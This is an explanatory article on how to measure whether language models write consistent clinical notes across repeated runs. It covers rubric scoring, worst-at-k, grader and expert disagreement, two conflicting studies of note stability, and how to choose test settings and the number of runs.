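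### Rating consistency directly

Human judges can also read the runs side by side and rate how consistent they are. Gandini, Lindskog and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*, using nine questions from an international expert consensus on bone stress injuries, the overuse injuries that lead to stress fractures in runners. Three people each put every question to five chatbots, using separate devices and new accounts or private browser windows.

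Two reviewers compared the three answers to each question. They gave 3 points for answers that were nearly identical in content, 2 for minor variations in phrasing or emphasis, and 1 for substantial differences in meaning or information.

| System | Mean consistency (1 to 3) |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 2.56 |
| Perplexity | 2.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2.22 |
| Claude 4 | 2.17 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 1.89 |

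Nine questions and two reviewers give 18 ratings per system, so the means for Gemini and Claude correspond to totals of 40 and 39 points. If one reviewer had changed one rating by one step, the two would have tied. The 12-point gap between ChatGPT and Copilot is more convincing, though the researchers report no significance test for it.

The two reviewers agreed closely. Gwet's AC2, which corrects for chance agreement as Krippendorff's alpha does, was 0.95 overall. It fell to 0.66 on questions where the consensus experts had been unanimous, but that figure is based on only 15 sets of answers and has a confidence interval of 0.22 to 1.00. Small disagreements lower AC2 only slightly here, because Gandini and colleagues weighted disagreements by the square of their size.

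High agreement shows only that the reviewers applied the scale in the same way. The scale itself may not separate harmless differences from dangerous ones. Three notes on Russell that give the same facts in different words might get 2 points, but so might three notes that differ only in one dose, if the reviewer treats that as a small change in a long text. A better scale would rate wording and content separately and record any contradiction.

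### Physician-written rubrics

A rubric is a checklist with points. The best-known medical example is OpenAI's HealthBench, which *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes as 5,000 health conversations developed with 262 physicians from 60 countries. Physicians wrote criteria for the answers, each worth between −10 and +10 points, and a model (originally GPT-4.1) decides which criteria an answer meets. Rubric scores usually divide the points earned by the total of the positive points:

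$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i p_i m_i}{P^+}$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the points for criterion *i*, *m<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not, and *P<sup>+</sup>* is the sum of all positive points. A small rubric for Russell's note might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Gives oxycodone every six to eight hours | +8 |
| Records a half-centimetre kidney stone | +5 |
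| Asks him to return in one to two weeks | +4 |
| Mentions his father's kidney stones | +3 |
| Gives a wrong dose or interval | −10 |

A note that omits only the father scores 17/20, or 0.85. One that omits only the interval loses 8 points and scores 0.60. One that gives a wrong interval loses those 8 points and another 10, so it scores 0.10. The rubric therefore penalises a contradiction far more than an omission, whereas the overlap between lists of facts did not.

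This protection weakens as rubrics grow. If the rubric had another 80 points for other content and the note earned them all, the note would still score 0.82 despite the wrong interval. *ClinConsensus* (2026) calls HealthBench's scoring compensatory for this reason and uses a threshold instead.

HealthBench Professional, a newer set of 525 conversations with clinicians, has 1,135 criteria. Another problem arises when one criterion combines several items, as in "at least one of the following". *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) examines the resulting failures. Two notes can pass such a criterion with entirely different content, so identical rubric scores don't prove that runs agree.

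Published HealthBench scores are mostly averages. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 with thinking scored 67.2% and GPT-4o scored 32.0%. It also reported that by June 2026 the free GPT-5.5 Instant was close to its best models on a combination of health tests that included HealthBench Professional. Neither result shows how often a model gives one bad answer among several good ones.

### The worst of several runs

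HealthBench measures this risk with worst-at-*k*, the score to expect from the worst of *k* answers to the same prompt. Ma, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Action Gap by Evaluating LLMs in Dynamic Dental Clinical Scenarios*, define it for *M* cases as:

$$\text{Worst@}k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\min_{s \in S_k(R_j)} s$$

*R<sub>j</sub>* is the set of scores for case *j*, and *S<sub>k</sub>* is a random sample of *k* of them. Suppose four notes on Russell score 1.00, 1.00, 0.85 and 0.10. Averaging over every possible sample gives:

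| *k* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-at-*k* | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.10 |

The average of 0.74 looks respectable, but the worst of two notes would score only 0.50 on average.

In *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) had six models answer 60 clinical cases ten times each at a temperature of 1.0. The best, MedGPT, lost about a third of its score by *k* = 10. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B lost two thirds, and DeepSeek-R1 ended at about 0.4. Some of the researchers work for Medlinker, which makes MedGPT, so the ranking needs independent confirmation.

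A low worst-at-*k* can come from consistently poor answers as well as from instability, which is how Wang and colleagues interpret it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's worst-at-*k* ended below 0.1, but its average on the benchmark's 30 criteria never exceeded 0.37 even without selecting the worst answers. Four notes that all scored 0.10 would give 0.10 at every *k*, although their scores would be perfectly stable. The drop from *k* = 1 is therefore more informative about stability than the final value.

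For verdicts that are either right or wrong, *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) separately reports the share of cases that a system gets right on every attempt and the share on which all attempts give the same verdict, correct or not.

Ma, Gu and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found that worst-at-*k* fell for every model as *k* rose. Adding an answer can never raise the minimum, so the useful finding is how the drop varied by task. It was smallest on multiple-choice questions and largest in long dialogues with a simulated patient. The patient was also a language model, so its replies may have differed between runs. The dialogues therefore test the stability of a whole conversation, which is broader than intra-prompt stability.

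### Can a model do the grading?

Worst-at-*k* selects for the grader's mistakes as well as the writer's. Suppose a model writes the same perfect note ten times, and each time there is a 5% chance that the grader wrongly withholds the 8 points for the oxycodone. There is then a 40% chance that at least one note loses those points, which makes the worst score 0.60.

Such errors are common enough to matter. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), three strong models graded 2,039 pairs of HealthBench answers, each pair consisting of an original and a version with an inserted error. The models' overall results were fairly similar, but on single pairs they agreed only moderately better than chance. Averaging over thousands of answers removes much of this noise, but taking the minimum of ten scores does not.

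Physicians disagree with each other about as much as model graders disagree with them. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1's verdicts had a macro F1 of 0.709 against physicians' verdicts. Macro F1 gives "met" and "not met" equal weight, so a grader can't do well by always choosing the more common verdict. Physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the theme. In a smaller test by Wang and colleagues on 411 cancer-related criteria, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.601, compared with an average of 0.625 for five oncologists. DeepSeek-R1 also graded its own answers, and this test doesn't address any bias that may have caused.

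Ma, Gu and colleagues report much higher agreement, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 between a model grader and individual experts. The study had six models, and the endpoints, 0.8286 and 0.9429, are values that rankings of six items can produce. The result therefore probably shows that the grader ranked the models in nearly the same order as the experts did, which is easier than noticing a wrong dose in one of ten notes.

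Specific criteria make a model grader more useful. *LiveMedBench* (2026) reports that a model grading without a rubric scored answers too high, favoured long ones and often missed safety hazards. A tester can estimate the remaining noise by having the model grade the same note several times and by adding pairs of identical notes to those it rates for consistency, and human judges need the same checks.

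### How much do experts vary?

A model's variation is easier to interpret when compared with that of human experts. HealthBench has one of the largest datasets on expert variation, with 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians. They disagreed on 22.5% of cases, each of which paired one answer with one criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Missing information mattered more. Physicians disagreed on 28% of cases where the question was ambiguous or lacked context, but on only about 13% where the only uncertainty was medical or there was no uncertainty. Clearer prompts and source material should therefore make human judges somewhat more consistent.

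Experts seem to disagree most about harm. In the bone-stress study, five clinical experts also rated the quality of single answers. Their agreement (AC2) was 0.84 for accuracy but 0.29 for potential harm. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found similarly poor agreement among three mental health experts, especially on the highest-stakes items. The disagreement was systematic and reflected different clinical approaches, so adding more raters wouldn't show who was right.

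Much less is known about how often experts disagree with themselves, and the clearest figures come from pathology. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached only 48% agreement on atypia, a borderline finding. In another study, pathologists who read the same atypia biopsies twice agreed with their own earlier reading 53% of the time. The studies aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that much of the disagreement between experts may come from individual experts being inconsistent. HealthBench can't be used to test this, because no physician graded the same case twice.

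For clinical notes, the fairest comparison for a model's repeated runs is one doctor writing the same note on two occasions. The difference between a model's note and an expert's should instead be compared with the difference between two doctors' versions of the note. Suppose one doctor's two versions have a BERTScore of 93 and two doctors' notes have a BERTScore of 86. A model whose notes score 97 with each other and 87 with a doctor's would then be more repeatable than a doctor, and no further from the doctor's note than a colleague's would be. Judging the repeated runs against 86 would be too lenient, because two doctors also differ in training and habits.

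The benchmark should measure errors as well as similarity, because a note can score high on similarity and still give a wrong dose. Human performance may not be a good enough standard either, since reviewers found 1.3 incorrect statements per note written by practising doctors.

Some of the data for such comparisons already exist. WHBench has several independent expert answers to each question, and Moramarco and colleagues have published their annotations, including five reviewers' notes on each consultation, though these are rough notes rather than finished records. Neither study was designed to have an expert write the same text twice. To fill that gap, doctors would need to write up a set of recorded consultations, then write up the same ones again some weeks later, once they had forgotten their first versions.

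## Are model-written clinical notes stable across runs?

Two research teams have had models write whole clinical notes several times from the same prompt, and they reached opposite conclusions. In April 2024, Kernberg and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's notes varied too much and had too many errors for clinical use. In May 2025, Carandang and colleagues concluded that all twelve models they tested did well on intra-prompt stability.

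| | Kernberg and colleagues | Carandang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4, in ChatGPT | 12, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Conversations | 14 | 112 |
| Runs per conversation | 3, in the same chat | 10, as separate requests |
| Temperature | ChatGPT's own setting, which users can't see | 0 |
| How they compared the notes | Expert checklist | Exact match and BERTScore |

All of these models came out before 2025, so neither conclusion is a good guide to current models. The conclusions differ at least partly because the studies used different methods.

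### GPT-4 and the checklist

Kernberg and colleagues recorded consultations with actors trained to play patients, whose problems ranged from pneumonia to a breast mass. They gave ChatGPT each transcript and a one-line prompt asking for a note in SOAP format (subjective, objective, assessment and plan, the usual parts of a medical note). Two raters compared the 42 notes with a list by experts of what each should contain. They found an average of 23.6 errors per case, with a range of 5.7 to 64.7.

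| Type of error | Share of errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 86.3% | No echocardiogram results for a patient with heart failure |
| Addition | 10.5% | A patient "noncompliant" with medication, which nobody had discussed |
| Incorrect fact | 3.2% | A decision on hospital admission left for later, when the doctor had recommended admission now |

Notes on the same case could differ in length by nearly 50%. On average, 53% of the listed elements were correct in all three notes, though this ranged from 22% to 79% across cases. Nearly 30% were correct in only one or two notes, which leaves about 17% that were wrong or missing in all three.

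The 53% measures correctness as well as stability, because an element missing from all three notes lowers it even though the notes agree. The 30% of elements that changed between correct and incorrect is a better measure of instability. Each of these elements differs in two of the three possible pairs of notes, so two notes on the same patient disagreed on just under 20% of the list on average. In the knee-replacement study by Ma and colleagues, the equivalent figure for ChatGPT-5.5 was 16.7%. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but this kind of variation evidently persists in a much newer model.

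Some of the variation may come from the raters. Verma, Bains and colleagues (2026), two of whom had also worked on the GPT-4 study, used a similar checklist in *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*. Their three physicians' first judgements had a kappa of 0.58 (kappa, like alpha, corrects for chance agreement). If raters disagree that often, some elements will appear to change between notes when only the raters' judgement has changed.

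GPT-4 was most accurate on the objective part of the note, which covers examinations and test results. A median of 87% of elements were correct there, compared with 64% in the history of the present illness and 67% in the assessment and plan. Accuracy also fell as transcripts got longer and had more facts to record. The errors extended beyond background details to the plan, where a note on Russell would list his oxycodone.

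The quality ratings are weaker evidence. The notes averaged 29.7 on the PDQI-9, closer to the benchmark for bad notes (26.2) than the one for good notes (36.6), and the ratings varied between notes on the same case. But one team member gave all the ratings. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 220 emergency department notes in which two raters' PDQI-9 scores had a correlation of only 0.07.

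### Three notes in one chat

The biggest flaw in the GPT-4 study is that the three notes on each patient were not independent. The researchers opened a new chat for each patient but made all three requests in it, so GPT-4's input for the second note included the first request and the first note. Every run must have the same input, which means that, strictly speaking, only the first note on each patient counts as a run.

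This could have made the 30% too high or too low. An earlier note can serve as a template, which would make the later ones more similar. But people who repeat a request in a chat usually want something different, so a model trained on conversations may vary the later notes more.

The prompt probably contributed to the omissions, because it didn't ask for a complete note or mention any of the elements on the experts' list. Verma and colleagues found that a more detailed prompt helped. They tried several versions on a single case. Over the first two revisions, the share of elements that Claude 3.5 Sonnet got right rose from 57% to 74%, omissions fell from 32% to 17%, and the note grew from 364 to 515 words.

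Claude's accuracy fell to 69% after the next prompt revision, and another model's had fallen from 66% to 43% after a single revision. Verma and colleagues report no repeated runs, so they can't tell whether the revised prompt was worse or the model happened to write a less accurate note. If GPT-4's variation is typical, differences of this size could arise without any change to the prompt.

### Twelve models at temperature 0

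Carandang and colleagues took their transcripts from aci-bench, a public collection of 207 doctor–patient conversations with matching notes, described in *Aci-bench* (Yim, Fu and colleagues, 2023). For the 112 conversations in this test, a doctor spoke with a volunteer who acted out a list of symptoms. Software drafted the notes, and experts checked and rewrote them. The material was originally for marketing demonstrations, so the notes had invented details such as blood pressures, which annotators later marked for removal. They seem to have missed the "no masses" in the note on Russell.

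Real consultations are somewhat harder than those in aci-bench. Yim and colleagues compared 20 aci-bench conversations with 163 real ones from family medicine. The real notes averaged 683 tokens, and the aci-bench notes averaged 492. Annotators could trace 95% of the sentences in the aci-bench notes to the transcript, but only 84% of those in the real notes. Shorter notes give runs fewer chances to diverge, so the results may overstate how stable the same models would be in a clinic.

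These are the medians over the 112 conversations:

| Model | Identical pairs of notes | BERTScore between runs | BERTScore with expert's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B | 100% | 100 | 80.5 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 100% | 100 | 83.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 100 | 85.6 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 80% | 100 | 85.9 |
| Mistral Small | 62% | 100 | 85.7 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 36% | 98.4 | 83.7 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 22% | 96.3 | 86.7 |
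| Mistral Large | 9% | 97.8 | 84.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4% | 96.1 | 85.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 96.9 | 86.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 97.5 | 87.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 97.4 | 87.3 |

In the exact-match results at temperature 0, three models usually wrote the same note every time, while three others usually wrote ten different ones. Carandang and colleagues say that every output of the first three was identical. However, they report only that the median and the 25th and 75th percentiles were 100%, which supports the claim for about three quarters of the conversations. The lowest quarter could have scored less.

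The differences between models may also partly reflect the servers. Amazon's Bedrock service ran all the models except OpenAI's, and the researchers couldn't control how it grouped requests into batches. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026), which also used Bedrock, Claude models removed identifying details from clinical notes, and their results still varied over five trials at temperature 0. Bedrock offers no way to set a seed.

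### A median that ignores the odd note out

Only five models have a perfect BERTScore between runs, and they are the five for which more than half of the pairs of notes were identical. This is because the researchers, according to the study's flow chart, took the median over each patient's 45 pairs and then the median over all patients. If 23 of a patient's pairs are identical, and so score 100, the patient's median is 100 regardless of the other 22 scores.

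For example, nine identical notes and one different note would give Llama 3.1-70B's rate of 80%. If the different note gave Russell ten times the right dose of oxycodone, the median over the pairs would still be 100, while the average would at least fall below 100.

The perfect scores therefore add nothing to the exact-match rates. A model whose ten notes are all identical gets the same semantic consistency score as one that writes an odd note for a typical patient. Carandang and colleagues, however, suggest that semantic consistency might be enough on its own to measure intra-prompt stability.

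Their statement that every model scored above 96 is also true only of the typical patient. For Llama 3.1-405B, the 25th and 75th percentiles were 6.3 points apart. Since no score can exceed 100, the middle pair of its notes had a similarity score of 93.7 or lower in about a quarter of the conversations.

BERTScore may not have covered the whole of each note either. Yim and colleagues decided against using it on full notes because the notes were often too long for the encoder. *Overview of the MEDIQA-Chat 2023 Shared Tasks* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition that used aci-bench. For the same reason, the competition ranked full notes by the words they shared with the expert's note and used BERTScore only for separate sections. Carandang and colleagues don't mention splitting the notes.

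The results for Mistral Small suggest that BERTScore missed some differences. The model's median exact-match rate was 62%, and the 25th and 75th percentiles were 33 points apart. With ten notes, the rate can't fall between 80% and 100%, so the 75th percentile must have been about 80% at most, which puts the 25th at about 47% or lower. In roughly a quarter of the conversations, fewer than half of the pairs matched, so the middle pair was not identical. Yet the BERTScore at the 25th percentile was 100. The notes in these pairs may have differed only by a comma or a space, or only in text beyond the encoder's length limit. We can't determine which from the published figures.

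### A comparison with the wrong number

Carandang and colleagues treat similarity to the expert's note as correctness. To show that their scores are good, they compare them with 60.8, which they wrongly give as the BERTScore of the best model in an earlier study. That study, *WangLab at MEDIQA-Chat 2023* (Giorgi, Toma and colleagues, 2023), reports 60.8 as the average of BERTScore, ROUGE-1 (which counts shared words) and BLEURT (a model trained to score similarity). It doesn't give a separate BERTScore for the best model, which used GPT-4. The study's other system, a smaller model trained on the competition's data, averaged 57.9 on the three measures and had a BERTScore of 70.7.

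Even 70.7 isn't comparable with the scores of 80 to 87. Ben Abacha and colleagues note that the competition's official encoder was deberta-xlarge-mnli. Carandang and colleagues don't name their encoder, but they used Hugging Face's software, which doesn't rescale scores by default.

If they used roberta-large, which has a baseline of about 83, their correctness scores are hard to take at face value. In *Different hug_trans version cause different BertScore* (dzf0023, 2023), a user of the software complains that "aaaaaa" scores 80.9 against "hello there". Llama 3.2-1B's notes scored slightly lower, 80.5, against the experts' notes, though they were surely more relevant than "aaaaaa". A raw score in the eighties is therefore very weak evidence of accuracy.

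Yim and colleagues offer a better baseline. One of their methods didn't write a note at all. It found the most similar conversation in the training data and submitted that patient's note instead. They compared these borrowed notes with GPT-4's, using BERTScore and medcon, a measure of how many medical concepts two texts share:

| Section of the note | BERTScore, borrowed note | BERTScore, GPT-4 | Medcon, borrowed note | Medcon, GPT-4 |
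|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | 72.1 | 63.3 | 23.0 | 44.3 |
| Examination | 74.6 | 71.8 | 24.6 | 42.6 |
| Test results | 66.2 | 68.3 | 8.9 | 26.7 |
| Assessment and plan | 70.4 | 64.3 | 24.7 | 42.4 |

Another patient's note got a higher BERTScore than GPT-4's note in three of the four sections. The other patients' notes had the right headings and phrasing because the whole collection shared the same experts' style. GPT-4 did much better on Medcon, which compares medical concepts. Those matter more to a doctor, although Medcon counts "vomiting" and "no vomiting" as the same concept. A model with a higher BERTScore against the expert's note may therefore have copied the experts' style better without recording more of the facts.

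### Was Llama 3.1-70B the most reliable?

Carandang and colleagues name Llama 3.1-70B the most reliable model, followed by Mistral Small, and recommend that hospitals run these models on their own computers. The ranking depends on first requiring a perfect BERTScore between runs. Among the five models that meet this requirement, Llama 3.1-70B produces the notes most similar to the experts' notes.

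Its lead over Claude 3.5 Haiku is 0.3 points. Within each model, scores for the middle half of the conversations span about a point or more, and the study reports no test of whether such a small gap could be chance. Haiku was ahead by 20 points on exact matches. The perfect BERTScores are medians, so there is no good reason to treat the two models as equally stable and choose between them based on a 0.3-point difference.

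Without that requirement, GPT-4o mini is also a candidate. Its notes were 1.4 BERTScore points closer to the experts' than Llama 3.1-70B's were, but it rarely wrote the same note twice. The choice between them depends on how much stability matters, and BERTScore doesn't measure how many doses each model got wrong.

The study is inconsistent about whether Haiku or OpenAI's models wrote notes more similar to the experts' notes. Haiku is ahead in one passage but behind in the conclusion. The results table supports the conclusion, with scores of 85.6 for Haiku and 87.0 and 87.3 for the OpenAI models.

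A hospital may still have good reasons to run an open model itself, above all to keep patients' data on site. But the stability results come from models run on Amazon's servers and may not hold on a hospital's own machine.

### Why the verdicts differ

The choice of model is the least convincing explanation for why the two studies disagree about whether the differences between notes mattered. Carandang and colleagues didn't test the original GPT-4, but GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were among the three models that usually gave no identical pairs. By this measure, both studies found that OpenAI's models wrote a different note each time.

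Settings probably explain more. Carandang and colleagues set the temperature to 0, while ChatGPT's hidden setting allowed variation. The second study's requests also didn't share a chat, and its prompt listed 17 possible headings, such as "Family history" and "Medications", which indicated what to include and left less freedom over the structure.

The method of comparison may matter just as much. Suppose two notes share 80% of their tokens, and the remaining 20% of each has no counterpart in the other. If the unmatched part scores roberta-large's baseline of 0.83, the BERTScore would be roughly 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.83, or 0.966. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score between runs was 0.969 and GPT-4o's was 0.975. Kernberg and colleagues' notes disagreed on just under 20% of the checklist. The same pair of notes could therefore look unstable by the checklist and stable by BERTScore.

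BERTScores of 96 or 97 can't rule out that a fifth of the content changed in GPT-4o's notes. They don't show that it did, because rewording also lowers BERTScore.

GPT-4's scores looked stable between runs in one study. Giorgi and colleagues ran the March 2023 version three times on 20 aci-bench conversations at a temperature of 0.2, with up to three example notes in the prompt. The average score over the 20 notes had a standard deviation of less than 0.1 points between runs. Three physicians preferred GPT-4's notes about as often as the experts' (24 times to 23), although one physician made 14 of the 24 choices for GPT-4.

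But this result only shows that the average was stable. Ma and colleagues warn that runs with similar totals may still disagree on individual items. The low temperature and the example notes may also have made the notes more alike, so either the settings or the method could explain Giorgi and colleagues' result.

Kernberg and colleagues published all 42 of their notes, so anyone could calculate the BERTScores between the three notes on each patient. Scores around 97 would mean that the method of comparison explains much of the conflict, while far lower scores would mean that GPT-4's notes really did vary more than those in the later study.

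To find out which setting mattered, researchers would need to change one thing at a time. Using the same 14 transcripts and one current model, they could compare temperature 0 with the default, a fresh chat with a shared one, and a one-line prompt with a detailed one, for a total of eight combinations. With three notes per patient for each combination, raters would have to check 336 notes against the experts' list, eight times as many as in the original study. Adding a second model would show whether the answer depends on the model. Each note would also need a BERTScore, to compare the two methods on the same texts.

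### What is known about newer models

No published study seems to have repeated one prompt to write whole clinical notes with models from 2026. The closest is an audit by Fox and colleagues of three commercial AI scribes, products that listen to a consultation and draft the note. They collected 565 notes on 142 consultations, including 45 consultations from aci-bench. In a strict review, two AI models confirmed at least one error in 31.3% of the notes. But two of the products wrote only one note per consultation, and the third wrote two from different templates, so the audit can't show whether a second attempt would have had the same errors.

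The audit does show how much an error count depends on the person or model counting. When Fox and colleagues replaced the reviewing model's strict instructions with lenient ones and changed nothing else, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Omissions made up 23.1% of their confirmed errors, compared with 86.3% in the GPT-4 study. But Kernberg and colleagues counted every missing item on a list, while the audit discarded omissions that its reviewers could defend, so the lower share doesn't show that newer products leave out less.

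If raters apply a standard consistently to three notes on the same patient, its strictness can't by itself explain why the notes differ, but it does affect how large the difference looks. For example, leaving Russell's father's kidney stones out of one of the three notes counts as instability only if they are on the list.

Studies of other medical tasks suggest that newer models still differ widely in stability. *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* ran models three times on each of 54 cases and scored every response out of 15. GPT-5.1's scores for the same case had an average standard deviation of 2.69 points, about twice that of Gemini 3 Pro (1.36) and more than twice that of the other models. In one case, GPT-5.1's scores were 11 points apart. Its overall average was unremarkable, so averages alone would not have revealed this variation.

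The choice of score also matters for newer models. In *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), models acted as agents that place orders in a patient's electronic record. An agent could get the same verdict from the benchmark on every run and still place materially different orders. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) scored repeated answers about bird flu with four different encoders. Agreement between the encoders on each prompt's repeatability was close for GPT-5 but only moderate for Gemini 3 Flash. A ranking of models based on one encoder, like the one that put Llama 3.1-70B first, might therefore change with a different encoder.

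## How should the runs be set up, counted and summarised?

Carandang and colleagues tested their models at temperature 0, which makes it easier to find out why notes differ. Kernberg and colleagues used ChatGPT with the settings any doctor would get, so their approach is better for predicting what doctors will see in a clinic.

### Temperature 0 or the usual settings?

Lin (2027) warns in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, that the settings that produce the most repeatable output may be the least representative of ordinary use. If a hospital's software runs a model at temperature 1, ten identical notes generated at temperature 0 are weak evidence about the notes its doctors will get.

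A tester can run every prompt at a temperature of 1, as long as the temperature stays the same throughout. If one prompt runs at 0.2 and another at 1, a difference between the notes could come from the prompt or from the temperature. Lin also makes this point about isolating causes.

Temperature 0 is more useful as a second test. It leaves mainly the variation from rounding on the server, but it is a poor guide to how often a clinic will see an error. Suppose a model writing the interval for Russell's oxycodone gives the wrong number a probability of 55% and the right one 45%. At temperature 1, about 55% of the notes are wrong. At temperature 0, nearly all of them are wrong, and the notes look stable. If the probabilities were reversed, the error would almost vanish from the test at temperature 0 but still appear in about 45% of the clinic's notes at temperature 1.

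Lowering the temperature may also help less than people expect. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) sent models the same risky requests up to 100 times. In a first test on one small model, about 5.5% of replies were unsafe or otherwise faulty at temperature 0, compared with 7.6% at temperature 1. These are averages over many prompts, so part of the 5.5% may come from prompts that failed every time.

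### Models without a temperature setting

Testers can't choose the temperature on some recent models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells programmers to leave the temperature out of their requests, and some values produce an error. Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, couldn't choose it for GPT-5 either. According to a user's table on OpenAI's forum, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature when its reasoning effort is set to "none".

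Models are harder to compare when they can't all run at the same temperature. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) ran seven models at temperature 0, but Claude Opus 4.8 didn't accept the setting on Amazon's Bedrock service. If its results had varied more than the others', the cause could have been either the model or the setting.

Reasoning effort, which controls how deeply a model reasons before it answers, is another setting to fix. The default is high for Claude Fable 5.2 but medium for Claude Opus 5.5. A tester who switches between them without setting the effort changes both the model and the effort, and Anthropic warns that the change in effort shows up only in cost, speed and results.

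### What to keep the same

A name like "GPT-5" doesn't identify a model precisely enough, because companies update their models. Cunha and Macedo also give the version, 2025-08-07. Lin argues that evidence of reliability expires with each new version. Companies can also update a model during a test, so it helps to record the time of every run and check whether notes from different days differ more than notes from the same day. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) couldn't make this check in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* because they submitted all five runs of each problem in one batch job and didn't know the order in which the runs were processed.

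The system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's prompt, also has to stay the same. Chat apps add their own, which the company can change without notice. Programmers with direct access to the model can write the system prompt themselves, but their results may not apply to the app.

The tester should start each run in a new session and switch off any feature that remembers earlier chats. Kernberg and colleagues instead generated three notes in each chat. If the software looks up documents before writing, the tester should save the documents from the first search and reuse them in every run.

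Providers differ in hardware and in the settings they accept. Zhou and colleagues wanted to run 16 models from five providers with the same temperature, output limit and top-p (which restricts the choice to the most probable tokens). The Claude models accepted a temperature but not top-p alongside it, and o4-mini accepted neither. The team listed these exceptions and excluded two models with inconsistent settings from its pooled results.

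Failed requests belong in the record too, because discarding a note that breaks off halfway and asking for another makes the model look more stable than it is. Zhou and colleagues counted a reply without usable code as a failure. When five requests for one problem returned nothing at all, they dropped that problem for every model so that all the models were tested on the same problems.

### How many runs?

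Suppose ten notes on Russell all have the right interval for the oxycodone. The model could still get it wrong fairly often. If each run has a probability *p* of an error, the chance of no errors in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

Any higher error rate would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time.

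| Runs | 95% upper bound on the error rate if no run fails | Chance of seeing a 5% error at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 14% |
| 10 | 26% | 40% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 79% |
| 100 | 3% | 99% |

A model that is wrong more often than right can still produce three runs without an error. An error that occurs in 5% of runs will usually not appear in ten runs, and it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

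Broadwater found no failures in three runs for 81.7% of prompt-model combinations, but longer series exposed occasional failures in some of them. For most prompts, the estimated failure rate settled after about 20 to 50 runs. Broadwater concludes that short tests systematically underestimate risk, which is true of the number of prompts that ever fail but not of the average failure rate. If a prompt fails in 5% of runs, a three-run test will show no failures 86% of the time and a failure rate of at least 33% the rest of the time, so the estimates still average 5%.

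The bound applies to one transcript. Suppose a tester generates ten notes for each of 112 patients and finds no errors in any of the 1,120 notes. Using 1,120 as *n* gives an upper bound of 0.3%. But if an error depends on something in the transcript, such as a misheard number, it may appear in all ten of a patient's notes or in none. Using the number of patients as *n* is more cautious and gives a bound of 2.6%.

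### More runs or more patients?

Adding patients usually improves an estimate of a model's average accuracy more than repeating runs does. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 99 coding problems, with five runs per problem at a temperature of 0.3. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed the automatic tests in all five runs or failed them in all five, so further runs would have added little. The team calculated that even unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval around the average score by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one.

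*How Low Can You Go* (2026) has a formula for what the extra runs are worth. If *k* is the number of runs per prompt, they provide as much information about the average as this many runs on separate prompts:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Here *ρ* is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance due to differences between prompts. It was 0.744 for the median model on the coding problems, so five runs of one problem gave about as much information about average accuracy as 1.3 runs on separate problems. Someone who can generate only 500 notes and only wants the average accuracy should therefore generate one note for each of 500 patients.

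That design can't measure stability, which takes at least two runs per patient. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three, which is enough for a rough estimate of how much of the variance comes from the runs. They also work out the most efficient number of runs when new inputs are expensive:

$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{run}}}{V_{\text{input}}} \times \frac{C_{\text{input}}}{C_{\text{run}}}}$$

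*V* is the variance from each source, and *C* is the cost of adding one more input or one more run. The variance ratio was 0.28 for the coding problems. If an expert needs four hours to prepare a new consultation and its checklist, and 15 minutes to check one note, the cost ratio is 16 and the best number of runs is about two. Testers should use the variance ratio from their own pilot, because clinical notes generated at a higher temperature may vary more than pass-or-fail results on code.

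Neither formula is designed to find a rare error on a particular transcript. A sensible compromise is to run every patient's transcript two or three times and a few difficult ones, such as those involving several drugs, 30 to 100 times.

### Why 190 pairs are not 190 observations

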